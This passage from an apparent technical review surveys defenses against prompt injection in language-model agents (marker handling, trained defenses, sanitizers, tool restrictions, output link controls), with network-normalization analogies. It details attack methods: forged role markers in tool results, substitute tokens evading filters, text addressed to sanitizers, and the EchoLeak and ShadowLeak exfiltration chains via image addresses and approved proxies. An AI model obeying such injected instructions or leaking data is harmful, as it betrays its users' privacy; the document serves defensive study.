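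Nameless tokenization also helped more when the system message included a warning that the user's message was data and that the model should ignore instructions in it. On Llama 3.1 8B, this warning reduced the success rate of the plain instruction to 4.1 percent, but a forged user turn still worked 98.3 percent of the time. Nameless tokenization cut the forged turn's success rate to 50.0 percent, and stripping the markers again worked better, cutting it to 45.3 percent. On Ministral 3 8B, nameless tokenization cut the rate from 99.0 to 23.3 percent, and stripping cut it to 0.7 percent. A builder whose users never need to discuss markers could reasonably strip them and also use nameless tokenization to catch whatever the filter misses. On GPT-OSS-20B, neither the warning nor any of the defenses made much difference.

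### How much the real marker adds

Zhan and colleagues found a much larger effect from reserved identifiers. They put a forged system turn into a tool result, with an instruction to call a harmful tool, and compared the real markers with the same characters encoded as ordinary tokens. Splitting a marker into ordinary tokens also lengthens the prompt, so they ran a control with the same number of tokens added elsewhere and found that the extra length made almost no difference.

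| Model | Real markers | Same text, ordinary tokens | Best substitute for the markers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 84.8% | 75.3% | 81.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 98.2% | 39.7% | 92.2% |
| GLM-4.5 | 71.5% | 11.1% | 70.4% |
| Seed-OSS-36B | 85.0% | 26.2% | 72.6% |

Both studies tested Llama 3.1 8B, and removing the identifiers barely affected Yang and colleagues' forged user turn on that model. The results may differ because of where the instruction was placed. A model already tends to follow instructions in a user's message, but it is less likely to follow one in a tool result unless it treats the instruction as a new turn.

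The last column of the table shows what a determined attacker can recover. For each model, Zhan and colleagues tried between 115 and 133 substitutes for the markers, without using any reserved identifiers. On three of the four models, the best substitute was an ordinary token whose input vector, the list of numbers that represents it in the model, was close to the real marker's. Such a token may not look like a marker to a person, so a filter that searches for similar spellings could miss it.

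Qwen3-8B depended less on the identifiers because it could infer from the text that a new turn seemed to have started. When the researchers switched off its written reasoning, the success rate with ordinary tokens fell from 75.3 to 35.8 percent, while the rate with real markers rose slightly.

### Mistaking a tool result for the user

Larger commercial models can make the same mistake. Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs*, put fake markers and a typical user request into tool results. On AgentDojo's workplace tasks, two models carried out the attacker's requests about as often when they came from the disguised tool result as when they came directly from the user. The rates were 29.7 percent versus 28.6 percent for Claude Opus 5, and 47.8 percent versus 49.8 percent for GPT-5.4. The test favored the attacker, who could insert any text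 without the tool altering it.

A model could avoid the mistake by finding the most recent real marker and reading the role that follows it. Models can do well in training without learning to do this, because ordinary conversations contain other clues to the role. For example, short requests usually come from users, and blocks of JSON usually come from tools. Edelman and colleagues found that some models relied more on content and others more on format. When they trained Qwen3.5-27B to resist misleading content, it remained vulnerable to fake markers in Qwen's own format. Training it against fake markers did not protect it against misleading content.

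They also built a detector that needs no examples of attacks. It uses a linear probe, a small classifier that estimates from the model's internal activity whether the model is treating each token as part of a tool result. The software that runs the model has a record of each message's source, so a mismatch between that record and the probe's estimate suggests a forgery. The web servers in Topcuoglu and colleagues' design similarly compare how they parsed a request. The probe separated forged from clean conversations almost perfectly, but it can't detect an injection that doesn't impersonate anyone. Asking the model who wrote a passage was less reliable, because an attacker could include an instruction to answer that the passage came from a tool.

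### Training models to treat data as data

Another approach is to train the model to ignore instructions in data, however an attacker presents them. StruQ takes the prompt and the data as separate inputs and uses reserved markers to keep them apart. At least half of the training examples are ordinary. The rest have an extra instruction in the data, sometimes preceded by a fake answer and fake markers. The model learns to respond only to the real prompt. On Llama 7B, this training reduced the success rate of the handwritten attacks to 1 percent or less with no loss of answer quality. An attack that used a language model to refine its wording still succeeded 9 percent of the time, and one that used the target model's gradients succeeded 58 percent of the time.

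*ASIDE* (Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues, 2025) changes the model itself. It splits the input vector of every data token into pairs of numbers and rotates each pair by 90 degrees, so that (a, b) becomes (−b, a). The same word is then represented differently in an instruction than in a document. With ordinary training and no examples of attacks, this lowered the average success rate of injections on one test from 14.7 to 4.9 percent.

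Yang and colleagues compared ASIDE with an ordinary model from the same base. None of their attacks succeeded more than 0.3 percent of the time against ASIDE, so there was almost nothing for nameless tokenization to improve. But ASIDE's accuracy on harmless inputs was 74.7 percent, 11.4 points lower than the ordinary model's 86.1 percent. Zverev and colleagues had reported only small losses on general tests of instruction-following, so the size of the loss may depend heavily on the task. ISE, a method that adds a learned offset to the vectors instead of rotating them as ASIDE does, reduced accuracy by only 1 point but let 26.0 percent of forged user turns through. Adding nameless tokenization to ISE reduced that to 2.0 percent, but raised the success rate of forged system turns from 20.6 to 63.2 percent.

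The newest results suggest that a large loss of accuracy is avoidable. Meta-SecAlign, a successor to StruQ, trains a model to prefer a good answer g, which ignores the injection, over a bad answer b, which obeys it. Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *SecPO*, found a flaw in that training. Write p for the probabilities of the model in training and q for those of the original, undefended model. For an injected input x, training increases

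m = β log [p(g | x) / q(g | r)] − β log [p(b | x) / q(b | r)],

where β is a constant and r is the input given to the original model for comparison. Meta-SecAlign sets r = x, which holds the new model close to the way the original behaves under attack. SecPO instead sets r to the clean version of the input, so the comparison is with how the original model behaves when nobody is attacking it. SecPO also trains on much stronger injections, each the best of 240 attempts by another language model.

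Chen, Peng and colleagues then let an attacker make up to 800 attempts at each of 80 AgentDojo cases. The attacker succeeded in 81.3 percent of cases against the undefended Qwen3.6-27B, 78.8 percent with Meta-SecAlign and 8.8 percent with SecPO. AgentDojo's fixed attacks had succeeded against Meta-SecAlign only 2.2 percent of the time. SecPO averaged 89.1 percent on six general benchmarks, almost the same as the original model's 88.9 percent.

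SecPO assumes that the surrounding software correctly labels untrusted text and that the text cannot escape its label. Many of the tokenizers that Yang and colleagues audited let text escape its label, so a builder should secure the tokenizer before relying on SecPO training.

*Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics* (2026) links trained defenses to shortcuts that make models refuse harmless requests. *Defusing Explosive Prompts* (2026) tested injected instructions that take effect only after a later message from the user. The 70-billion-parameter version of Meta-SecAlign blocked every instruction meant to take effect immediately, but 11.8 percent of the delayed attacks succeeded. By then the instruction was part of the conversation history, and an ordinary user message triggered it.

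## Removing instructions written in ordinary language

Securing the control markers does not stop an attacker who writes an instruction in plain words. In Yang and colleagues' tests, such instructions succeeded about 62 percent of the time against every marker defense. Since 2025, several groups have therefore built sanitizers that try to remove the instructions themselves. These work well against known attacks but much less well against attackers who adapt to them.

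### Why an instruction has no canonical form

A canonical form requires a definition of which texts are equivalent. An email might end with "Please reply by Friday," and how an agent should treat that sentence depends on the user's task. If the user asks the agent to list the deadlines in an inbox, the sentence is data. If the user asks it to handle routine email, the sentence is a request the agent should act on. If the user wants a translation, the agent should translate the sentence without obeying it.

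Let e be the email without that sentence and e′ the email with it. A sanitizer c that treats the sentence as an unwanted command has to remove it, so that

c(e) = c(e′).

But for the user who asked about deadlines, the two emails have different correct answers, so the sanitizer has to keep them apart:

c(e) ≠ c(e′).

No function of the text alone can do both. The sanitizer would need a separate equivalence relation for each task, and nobody has written one for any open-ended task.

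Handley and colleagues normalized only the lower protocol layers because nobody can track the state of every application. To remove instructions written in ordinary language, a language model's sanitizer would similarly have to know the user's task.

A good reply to this argument is that the software running an agent usually has the user's request and can pass it to the sanitizer, whereas a network normalizer had no such access. *PromptArmor* (Shi, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) argues that a capable model can then notice when a passage does not fit the task, even if its wording looks harmless. A human assistant also does this without a formal definition. Shi and colleagues think earlier researchers doubted the approach because they had tested weaker models with poorly written prompts.

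*Defending Against Prompt Injection with DataFilter* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) shows how much a filter depends on seeing the user's request. A filter trained without the request stopped every attack in AgentDojo, but only by deleting everything that resembled an instruction. Such a filter would delete the contents of a harmless AgentDojo email titled "TODOs for the week".

### Three ways to remove an instruction

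The first attempts rewrote the whole prompt. In 2023, Neel Jain and colleagues tested paraphrasing, in which another model rewords the prompt, and retokenization, which splits words into smaller tokens than usual. Both can disrupt strings of odd characters that an automated search has tuned to a model's exact tokens. They don't help against instructions in plain language, because a good paraphrase preserves the instruction's meaning.

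PromptArmor instead asks an ordinary language model to find the injection:

1. The model answers whether the text contains an injection and, if so, copies it out.
2. A program turns the copied words into a search pattern that tolerates differences in spacing and punctuation.
3. The program deletes whatever matches and passes the rest to the agent.

DataFilter is a version of Llama 3.1 8B that reads the user's request u and the untrusted text x, then writes out a clean copy. To train it, Wang and colleagues took about 19,000 ordinary examples and inserted an instruction from one example into the data of another. Training minimizes

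L = −log p(x_clean | u, x),

where x_clean is the data before the insertion. The filter thus learns to reproduce everything except the foreign instruction. The training set also includes unaltered texts, so that the filter learns to leave harmless data alone. Early versions sometimes deleted an injection and then invented an ending for the text, so Wang and colleagues added examples that stop abruptly. When a tool returns JSON, a program filters each name and value separately and rebuilds the structure, because filtering the whole string could break its syntax.

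The sanitizer in *CommandSans* (Das, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, 2025) removes every instruction addressed to an AI system, malicious or not, regardless of the user's task. It keeps instructions addressed to people, so "Reply by Friday" would normally stay in an email to a colleague. A small classifier labels the tokens that belong to instructions for AI systems, and a program deletes them. For the first version, the classifier learned from 4,000 harmless texts in which GPT-4 had marked the instructions.

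This rule comes closest to a canonicalization because it treats two texts as equivalent if they differ only in what they tell an AI system to do. But it also removes instructions that the user wants the agent to follow, such as a software project's notes for coding agents. *PARSE* (2026) offers the hypothesis that a classifier of this kind could also mistake the "shall" in a contract for a command. Das and colleagues found no significant loss on their own benchmarks, but those did not include legal or financial documents.

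### Results against known attacks

AgentDojo is the only test used for all three sanitizers. The table shows the share of attacks that succeeded and the share of tasks the agent completed without an attack. The first two rows use the most successful of four fixed attacks, and the other rows use a single strong attack. The CommandSans figures are for a later version with extra training data.

| Sanitizer | Agent's model | Attacks: before | Attacks: after | Tasks: before | Tasks: after |
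|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PromptArmor, as tested by Wang and colleagues | GPT-4o | 42.5% | 2.5% | 81.4% | 72.2% |
| DataFilter | GPT-4o | 42.5% | 1.2% | 81.4% | 79.4% |
| CommandSans | GPT-4o | 34.7% | 3.5% | 69.1% | 77.3% |
| CommandSans | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 5.0% | 0.7% | 88.7% | 84.5% |
| CommandSans | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 16.0% | 0.8% | 79.4% | 74.2% |

AgentDojo has only 97 tasks, so each one is worth about a percentage point. Deleting text from harmless data probably did not make GPT-4o better at the tasks, so the 8-point gain in the third row is probably due to chance. The smaller losses of 2 to 5 points could be too.

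Shi and colleagues reported better results for PromptArmor. With GPT-4.1 as both agent and guard, the attack success rate fell from 54.5 percent to zero, and the guard wrongly flagged only 0.56 percent of clean tool results. Wang and colleagues had to rebuild the system because its code was not public, and they changed the wording of its prompt. They attribute the 9-point loss in completed tasks to deletions of harmless content. One task can involve several tool results, so a low error rate per result can still cause a larger loss in completed tasks.

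The guard's accuracy depends heavily on how capable its model is. In Shi and colleagues' tests, the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model made almost no errors, while the 0.6-billion-parameter version wrongly flagged 62.6 percent of clean results and, with reasoning switched on, missed 75.7 percent of contaminated ones.

Deleting the suspicious passage is much less disruptive than stopping the agent. Das and colleagues also tested a detector that halts the agent whenever it finds an injection. No attack succeeded, but GPT-4o completed only 7.2 percent of its tasks, even when nobody was attacking.

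Other benchmarks reveal weaknesses that AgentDojo does not. On questions about computer code, the later version of CommandSans reduced the attack success rate only from 35.5 to 33.0 percent. It removed the instructions but left the malicious code beside them. On SEP, a test that inserts stray questions and commands into data, the cleaned text exactly matched the original in 82 percent of cases. In the rest, the sanitizer had left part of the insertion or removed something else.

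DataFilter adds less than 0.6 seconds and $0.0005 per task. It does poorly when the user's message is very long, so a developer may have to extract the actual request from a prompt full of tool descriptions and policies.

### Newer versions of the same idea

Sanitizers from 2026 differ in how they decide what to remove. *CausalArmor* (2026) gives a language model the user's request and has it keep only the facts relevant to that request. *No More, No Less* (2026), a study of agents that work in a terminal, includes a sanitizer prompt for the narrower job of removing injected instructions that are unrelated to the user's task. The narrower approach should preserve more useful text, but an attacker can try to make an instruction look related.

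*A Sentence Relation-Based Approach to Sanitizing Malicious Instructions* (2026) presents a method that works on whole sentences. The method finds one suspicious sentence and then groups it with any suspicious neighbors, because an injection may span several sentences.

*VIGIL* (2026) cleans the tool descriptions that an agent reads. Its sanitizer keeps each tool's purpose and the documentation of its inputs and outputs, and deletes all commands, recommendations and prohibitions. A tool description has a more predictable structure than an email, so a strict rule is easier to justify. The rule could still delete a useful warning, such as "never run this on the live database".

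*SPILLWAY* (2026) uses fixed rules, with no language model, to remove forged turns, instructions to the agent, and the wrapper that a benchmark puts around its attacks. A rule that matches a benchmark's own wrapper will improve the score on that benchmark, but the improvement is weak evidence that the rule stops other attacks.

### When the text addresses the sanitizer

A language model that cleans text has the same weakness as the model it protects. It reads its instructions and the untrusted text together, so a sentence in the text can influence how it cleans. Das and colleagues demonstrated this with GPT-4, using the same prompt used to label their training data. An email contained a message addressed to whatever system was looking for instructions, and GPT-4 returned the email with the attacker's real instruction unlabeled.

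CommandSans is based on a model with 279 million parameters that can label tokens but cannot follow instructions, so an attacker can still cause it to make mistakes but can't tell it what to do. SPILLWAY's fixed rules have the same advantage.

A capable model can also be hard to mislead this way. Wang and colleagues added messages addressed directly to DataFilter to the SEP test. The attacks succeeded 72.2 percent of the time against an undefended GPT-4o and 1.0 percent with the filter. Shi and colleagues found that GPT-4.1 often followed injected instructions when working as an agent, but missed only 0.13 percent of contaminated texts when used to detect them.

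PromptArmor only deletes text, so a misled guard might leave an injection in place or remove useful text, but it cannot add anything. DataFilter rewrites the whole text, so a successful attack on it could in principle insert new content. Deleting a passage can still join the words on either side into a new instruction, as stripping markers can, so a builder should check the cleaned text again.

### When attackers adapt

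All the figures in the AgentDojo table come from attacks that existed before the defense. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 defenses against attackers who adapted their attacks to each one, using automated methods and a competition with more than 500 people. Most of the defenses had originally reported attack success rates near zero, but the adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90 percent of the time against most of them. On AgentDojo, the attack success rate against Meta-SecAlign, one of the trained models from the previous section, rose from 2 to 96 percent. Among four detectors that inspect text before or after the main model, the most resistant let 71 percent of attacks through.

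None of the 12 was a sanitizer that removes instructions, but Wang and colleagues report results for two such sanitizers against the same kind of automated attack. The table compares them with three simpler defenses. Spotlighting marks untrusted text and tells the model to ignore instructions inside the marks. Sandwiching repeats the user's request after each tool result. PromptGuard is a small detector from Meta.

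| Defense | Best fixed attack | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.5% | 100% |
| Spotlighting | 32.1% | 99% |
| Sandwiching | 21.8% | 95% |
| PromptGuard | 35.7% | 94% |
| PromptArmor | 2.5% | 93% |
| DataFilter | 1.2% | 83% |

Shi and colleagues had run their own adaptive test, and PromptArmor let only 0.34 percent of attacks through. But those attacks succeeded just 37.0 percent of the time against an agent with no defense, compared with 54.5 percent for the fixed attacks. The 0.34 percent figure is therefore weak evidence of how PromptArmor would perform against a strong attacker.

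People also tried to defeat CommandSans in a test with an email agent, where they could see the source code and the words the sanitizer removed. They succeeded in 2.8 percent of attempts, compared with 34.4 percent without the defense. One type of attack exploited the way the classifier splits words into tokens, and retraining reduced the overall success rate to 1.7 percent. In one of 360 submissions, the attacker conveyed the goal without a direct instruction. This also got past the retrained version, because its rule covers only instructions.

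A low success rate offers limited protection if an attacker can keep trying. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability 3 percent, the chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds is

1 − 0.97^100 ≈ 95 percent.

Wang and colleagues have released DataFilter for anyone to use, so an attacker can practice on a private copy before planting text in a web page. Without a copy, the attacker could not practice, because they may never learn whether the planted text worked on the real target.

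In *PISmith*, Yin, Geng and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model to write injections, using only 100 examples and the defended system's responses. Its single attempts against Meta-SecAlign succeeded 87 percent of the time on average across 13 benchmarks, compared with 7 percent for the best fixed attack. They then tested seven other defenses, including PromptArmor and DataFilter, on a model with 4 billion parameters. None both withstood the attacks and preserved the model's performance on harmless inputs, and the more resistant defenses also blocked harmless text.

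Adaptive testing is spreading to agents that view web pages as images. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) gives an attacker up to ten rounds to refine a pop-up against each defense.

These results weaken the claim that a capable model can judge the context well enough. It can for most texts, but an attacker looks for the ones it misjudges. Wang and colleagues observed that successful injections may pose as a necessary step of the user's own task, where data and commands are hardest to tell apart. SecPO, which trains the main model instead of cleaning the text, still has the best result under heavy attack. Removal sanitizers remain useful against unsophisticated attackers, especially for builders who cannot retrain the main model.

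### Restricting what the text can affect

Another approach limits what an injection can do if the model reads it. In the simplest version, the agent selects the tools its task requires before it reads any untrusted text, and the software disables the rest. An agent summarizing email can then read messages but not send them.

A fixed plan sets the order of an agent's steps, and typed fields limit what can pass from one step to the next. Suppose a user asks an agent to find the reply deadline in an email and put it in a calendar. A model reads the email, but the software accepts only a date from the model. An attacker who wrote the email can supply a wrong date but cannot pass on an instruction to forward the inbox. If the date must fall within the next year, the field has 365 possible values and carries at most log₂ 365 ≈ 8.5 bits of information.

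A typed field also restores a definition of equivalence, which ordinary language lacks. In a date field, "Friday, June 5" and "5 June 2026" both become 2026-06-05, and a program can check the result.

CaMeL, a system that Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, combines these ideas:

1. One model receives only the user's request and writes the plan as a short program.
2. A second model, which cannot call tools, reads the untrusted text and fills in typed fields.
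3. An interpreter runs the program, tracks where each value came from, and checks a set of rules before each tool call.

The third step separates the flow of data from the flow of control. For example, a rule might forbid sending a private file to an address that came from a stranger's email. According to Das and colleagues, the CaMeL system completes 67 to 77 percent of tasks securely. A related system, FIDES, labels values by how much the agent can trust them and completely stops some types of attack.

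| Design | What it guarantees | What untrusted text can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Tools fixed in advance | The agent cannot use any other tool | Misuse the tools that the task needs |
| Fixed plan | The text cannot add or reorder steps | Supply harmful values to the planned steps |
| Typed fields | Only a value of the expected type gets through | Supply a wrong value of that type |
| Separated data flow | A value reaches a tool only if the rules allow it | Mislead the user through an answer or a permitted value |

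These guarantees hold however cleverly the attacker words the text, provided that the software is correct and the rules suit the task. Enforcing them also reduces task completion in ordinary use more than removal sanitizers do. Wang and colleagues found that choosing the tools in advance reduced completed tasks from 81.4 to 68.0 percent, and the best fixed attack still succeeded 6.9 percent of the time. Shi and colleagues measured a much larger loss with a different model. With attacks under way, the agent completed 18.8 percent of its tasks, compared with 64.3 percent without a defense, although only 0.8 percent of attacks succeeded. The loss seems to depend heavily on how well the model predicts which tools it will need.

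Some tasks do not fit such a design. If the user asks an agent to carry out the items on a to-do list, nobody can write the full plan before the agent reads the list. Wang and colleagues also point out that these designs do not stop attacks that leave the agent's actions unchanged. For example, a dishonest product page can distort a summary even if the agent that reads it has no tools.

Restrictions and sanitizers can work together. SPILLWAY checks the target of each action separately, so an injection cannot redirect the action even if the model obeys it. It still removes injections from the text, because a model that has read one may neglect the user's task even when the software blocks every harmful action. One of its rules removes any claim that a payee's bank account has changed, along with the new account number, even though such a claim contains no instruction. Some of these claims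 are true, so a user whose supplier has changed banks would have to give the agent the new number directly.

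## Restricting links, images and formatting in outputs

An agent with no tool for sending email can still leak private data through its answers. If an answer contains the address of an image, the program that displays the answer may fetch the image automatically, and the request can carry data to whoever runs the image's server. A builder who expects some prompt injections to get through must therefore also check the model's outputs. Network engineers did similar work on outgoing packets, which can reveal facts that a site wants to keep private.

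### Cleaning outgoing packets

A normalizer mostly changes incoming traffic, but Handley and colleagues also proposed some changes to outgoing packets. One was to encrypt packet identifiers so that an outsider could not use a machine inside the site as the uninvolved third party in a port scan. The encryption may break diagnostic tools that report identifiers back to the sender. Error messages quote the identifier of the packet that caused them, so the normalizer has to decrypt those copies for the messages to work.

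The victim of such a scan needs a different fix. A normalizer at the victim's site can follow every rejection with an extra packet that the third machine has to answer. The third machine then sends a packet whether or not the service exists, so the attacker learns nothing.

The fingerprint scrubber followed the same principle. Smart, Malan and Jahanian (2000), in *Defeating TCP/IP Stack Fingerprinting*, tested it against nmap, a program that identified a machine's operating system by sending it specially formed packets and comparing the replies with a database of more than 450 systems. The scrubber removed the differences that nmap relied on:

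| Clue | What the scrubber does |
|---|---|
| Order of the TCP options | Puts all known options in one fixed order |
| Amount of a packet quoted in an error message | Cuts the quotation to 8 bytes |
| Pattern in the first sequence numbers of connections | Adds a random number to each connection's sequence numbers |
| Replies to packets that belong to no connection | Blocks those packets before they reach the machine |
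| Speed of replies to pings | Drops replies that follow each other too quickly |

Nmap correctly identified a machine running FreeBSD when there was no scrubber, but with the scrubber in place it listed 14 possible operating systems from three vendors, all wrong. The scrubber hardly slowed the traffic, which flowed at 87.00 megabits per second, compared with 87.06 through a plain gateway.

Smart and colleagues' scrubber could not hide every clue to a machine's operating system. A scanner could simulate a lost packet and time the machine's recovery, and adding random delays would slow the connection without reliably hiding the differences between systems. Many machines also named their operating system in the greeting they sent to anyone who logged in. The scrubber did not change these greetings because each application would have needed its own rule.

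### Active wardens

Unlike an operating system, which reveals its identity by accident, a program that an attacker controls may hide data in packets deliberately. Researchers had discussed active wardens for almost two decades before Fisk, Fisk and colleagues (2003) described a working one for network traffic in *Eliminating steganography in internet traffic with active wardens*. They introduced minimal requisite fidelity, the least precision a message must keep to serve its open purpose, and allowed the warden to disturb any finer detail.

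Suppose a feature of a message can take m values, but its users only need k of them to stay distinct. If the warden merges the rest, the feature can secretly carry at most log₂ k bits instead of log₂ m. For a reserved field that must be zero, k is 1, so the warden can close the channel completely.

How to find k depends on the carrier, the kind of message that holds the hidden data. Fisk and colleagues distinguish structured carriers, such as TCP/IP packets, from unstructured carriers, such as images. A specification determines what each part of a structured carrier means, but unstructured carriers have no such specification, so the limit is what a person would notice. A warden can add faint noise to a photograph, but the same treatment would ruin a packet, where one wrong bit in an address sends the data to another machine. In *Covert Channels in IPv6*, Lucena, Lewandowski and Chapin classify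 natural language as an unstructured carrier.

Fisk and colleagues wrote software that hid messages in TCP/IP traffic, and a warden that stopped them. They concluded that a warden can completely eliminate certain hidden channels in structured carriers. According to Lucena and colleagues, wardens typically set reserved fields to zero, randomize identifiers, and require or forbid optional fields. They also found 22 possible channels in IPv6, the newer version of IP. In one, the sender can hide up to 2,038 bytes in a packet by adding options with unassigned numbers and marking them so that other machines skip them.

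The alternative to rewriting is to look for hidden messages and block only those. *Embedding Covert Channels into TCP/IP*, by Murdoch and Lewis, shows that this works against some schemes but not others. Earlier schemes put encrypted data into fields that seemed random, such as the first sequence number of a connection. They were easy to detect because real operating systems generate these numbers in characteristic patterns. Murdoch and Lewis then designed an encoding that imitates the patterns of Linux and OpenBSD, and nobody without the secret key can distinguish its output from ordinary numbers. A warden that changes every connection's sequence numbers would still destroy the message without having to detect it.

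Murdoch and Lewis agree that an active warden can remove most or all of the data hidden at the TCP/IP level. They expect it to have difficulty with images, which it may damage. Rewriting also requires memory and adds delay. Litzinger, Keller and Caviglione (2025) point out in *Optimization of Warden Network Functions for Mitigating Network Covert Channels* that each countermeasure is closely tied to a particular way of hiding data, so even for packets, one defense rarely covers many channels.

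### Closing channels without slowing the network

Xing, Kang and Chen (2020), in *NetWarden*, argue that the loss of speed had kept these defenses out of fast networks. Their system runs partly in a programmable switch, which can inspect and change every packet without holding up the traffic. It treats header fields in three ways:

- It clears unused fields or gives them harmless values.
- It replaces values that a connection needs, such as the first sequence number, and applies the same offset to every later packet.
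- It reduces the precision of values that vary for legitimate reasons.

The last group includes the receive window, a 16-bit number that specifies how much more data the recipient can accept. NetWarden can set its lower 8 bits to zero, so that 32,400 becomes 32,256. The sender may have to send slightly less at a time, but the field can now carry at most 8 hidden bits per packet instead of 16.

An attacker can also encode data in the timing of packets, with a short gap for 0 and a long gap for 1. To disrupt this, NetWarden holds back a batch of packets and releases them together. If a transfer takes k rounds of sending and waiting for a reply, and each round is delayed by Δ, the transfer takes kΔ longer. NetWarden avoids most of this delay by acknowledging data early on the recipient's behalf, so the sender continues at its usual pace and the transfer takes only about Δ longer. With 20 rounds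 and a delay of 50 milliseconds, the added time falls from one second to 50 milliseconds. NetWarden keeps a copy of the data in case the recipient never gets it.

NetWarden delays only connections that fail a statistical test, so the defense depends on that test. In *Evaluating and mitigating network covert channels in diverse traffic contexts*, Li and Song (2026) found that existing detectors were not reliable across different applications and that some raised many false alarms on harmless traffic.

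NetWarden also doesn't stop an attacker from sending data openly in the contents of a packet. Everything a language model writes travels in those contents, so a sanitizer for model outputs has to work on the answer itself.

### How an image address carries data out

A model's answer contains both structured and unstructured carriers. Its sentences are unstructured, and their wording can hide messages that checking against a specification would not reveal. Web addresses, formatting, file names and tool-call arguments follow written rules, so a sanitizer can treat them more like packet headers.

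A web address names a server and usually continues with more text, which the browser sends to that server. The server's owner can read this text in a log. Suppose an injected instruction makes a model end its answer with an image whose address points to the attacker's server and ends in "logo.png?id=" followed by the user's latest sales figure. When the chat window requests the image, the attacker receives the figure, even if the server returns no image.

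Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, analyze an attack of this kind on Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can read an employee's emails and files. Researchers at the company Aim Security discovered it in January 2025. The attacker only has to send the employee an email. When the employee later asks Copilot a question, the system may retrieve that email along with internal documents, and the model follows the instructions in it. The attack got past several safeguards:

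| Safeguard | How the attack got past it |
|---|---|
| A classifier looked for injected instructions | The email read like a business request to its human recipient |
| A filter removed links to outside sites | The attack used a less common way of writing a link |
| The user had to click a link to open it | The attack used an image, which loaded automatically |
| The browser loaded images only from approved sites | An approved Microsoft Teams service fetched the attacker's address |

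The email also told Copilot not to mention it, so the employee would see at most a broken image.

The link filter failed because two programs parsed the same text differently. Copilot writes its answers in Markdown, which marks formatting with punctuation. A Markdown link usually gives the address right after the link's text, but a reference-style link gives only a label there and puts the address elsewhere in the answer. Microsoft's filter missed reference-style links, but the program that displayed the answer accepted them. A developer can avoid this by parsing the answer once, checking every link and image in the result, and displaying that result.

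The list of approved sites failed for a different reason. The browser contacted only a server on the list, as intended, but that server would fetch any address it was given. An operator who approves a site also approves whatever that site does with the requests it receives.

Microsoft fixed the flaw in May 2025, a month before the public disclosure, and knew of no attacks on customers. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that Microsoft rated the flaw's severity at 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5. According to Reddy and Gujral, Microsoft now removes reference-style links and embedded images from outside content before Copilot reads it. Microsoft also reportedly lets customers stop Copilot from using outside messages in some situations. This is safer but makes Copilot less useful for answering questions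 about those messages.

### Comparing the controls

Companies have tried several ways to control links and images, and each leaves something open.

| Control | What can still go wrong | What the user loses |
|---|---|---|
| Block remote images | The user may click a link that contains the data | Charts and pictures stored on other sites |
| Don't make links clickable | The user may copy the address into a browser | Convenience |
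| Allow only approved sites | An approved site may pass the data on | Useful sites that nobody has approved |
| Ask the user before opening an address | The address may look harmless | Time, and attention to later warnings |
| Remove addresses from the answer | The filter may miss an unusual form | Sources that the user could check |

Blocking remote images is a sensible default for most chat programs because it stops the leaks that need no action from the user. Amazon went further after a similar flaw in its assistant Amazon Q for Business. *Trust No AI* (2024) reports that the company stopped making links clickable.

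Asking the user is a weak defense if the user can't recognize the data. *Trust No AI* describes an earlier attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, discovered in February 2024, in which an email made the assistant search the user's inbox and put what it found into a link as invisible characters. The link looked ordinary, and clicking it sent the data to the attacker. Microsoft fixed the flaw in July 2024. Showing the complete address, with invisible characters labeled, would have exposed the hidden data. But many legitimate addresses contain long codes, and a person can't tell whether a code identifies a product or contains an encoded password.

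A sanitizer can also redact only the private data in the address and leave the rest in place. This works if the sanitizer knows what to search for and the data appears in its original form. An attacker can evade the search by telling the model to reverse or encode the data first.

All these controls work only if the request passes through them. In an attack called ShadowLeak, an email with hidden instructions made ChatGPT's Deep Research agent find private data in a Gmail inbox and visit an address containing it. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* explains that the request came from the provider's servers, so the user's browser and the employer's monitoring software might never record it. A browser's list of approved sites would not have helped. Similarly, Smart and colleagues' scrubber could protect a network only if all its traffic passed through one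 connection. An agent that can browse, send email and display images can send data out in several ways, so a builder should either route them all through one checkpoint or apply the same rules to each.

### Counting the bits

The amount of data that an address can carry depends on how freely the model can write it. Suppose that it can choose 20 characters of the address from an alphabet of 64 symbols, such as letters, digits and two punctuation marks. Each character carries log₂ 64 = 6 bits, so the address carries

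20 × log₂ 64 = 120 bits,

or 15 bytes. That is enough for a 15-character password. If the model can instead choose only one of eight complete addresses that the builder has approved, the choice carries

log₂ 8 = 3 bits.

A 16-digit card number contains 16 × log₂ 10 ≈ 53 bits. One unrestricted address could easily carry it, while an attacker limited to the eight approved addresses would need 18 choices. A sanitizer that checks each answer on its own would find nothing wrong. One that keeps a record could detect an unusual number of requests, or limit how many an agent can make in a session.

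An answer with several links can also hide data in their order. Eight different links can be arranged in 8! = 40,320 ways, so their order can carry about 15.3 bits. The sanitizer can remove this channel by sorting the links alphabetically, as the fingerprint scrubber does when it puts TCP options in a fixed order. Even if the sanitizer also removes duplicates, the model can still choose which of the eight links to include, which carries up to 8 bits. Sorting does no harm to a list of sources, but a list of hotels ranked from best to worst would lose its ranking. Minimal requisite fidelity therefore depends on what the user asked for, even for a structured part of the answer.

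These figures are upper limits. An attacker gets the data only if they can see which addresses the system requested or displayed, for example by running one of the approved sites or reading its visitor statistics.

### What an approved list leaves open

The 3-bit limit holds only if the builder approves complete addresses. Many builders approve a site and allow any text after its name, which restores all 120 bits. This is harmless if the site's owner is trustworthy and nobody else can read the requests, but dangerous if the site hosts pages for many customers, because the attacker may be one of them. Some sites also redirect visitors to any address included in the request, which has the same effect as the Teams service in EchoLeak.

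A builder can reduce these risks by testing each approved site for redirects and for services that fetch other addresses, and by removing any part of an address that the page does not need. The builder can also have ordinary software prepare a numbered list of links. The model picks a number and the software supplies the address, so the model never writes an address itself.

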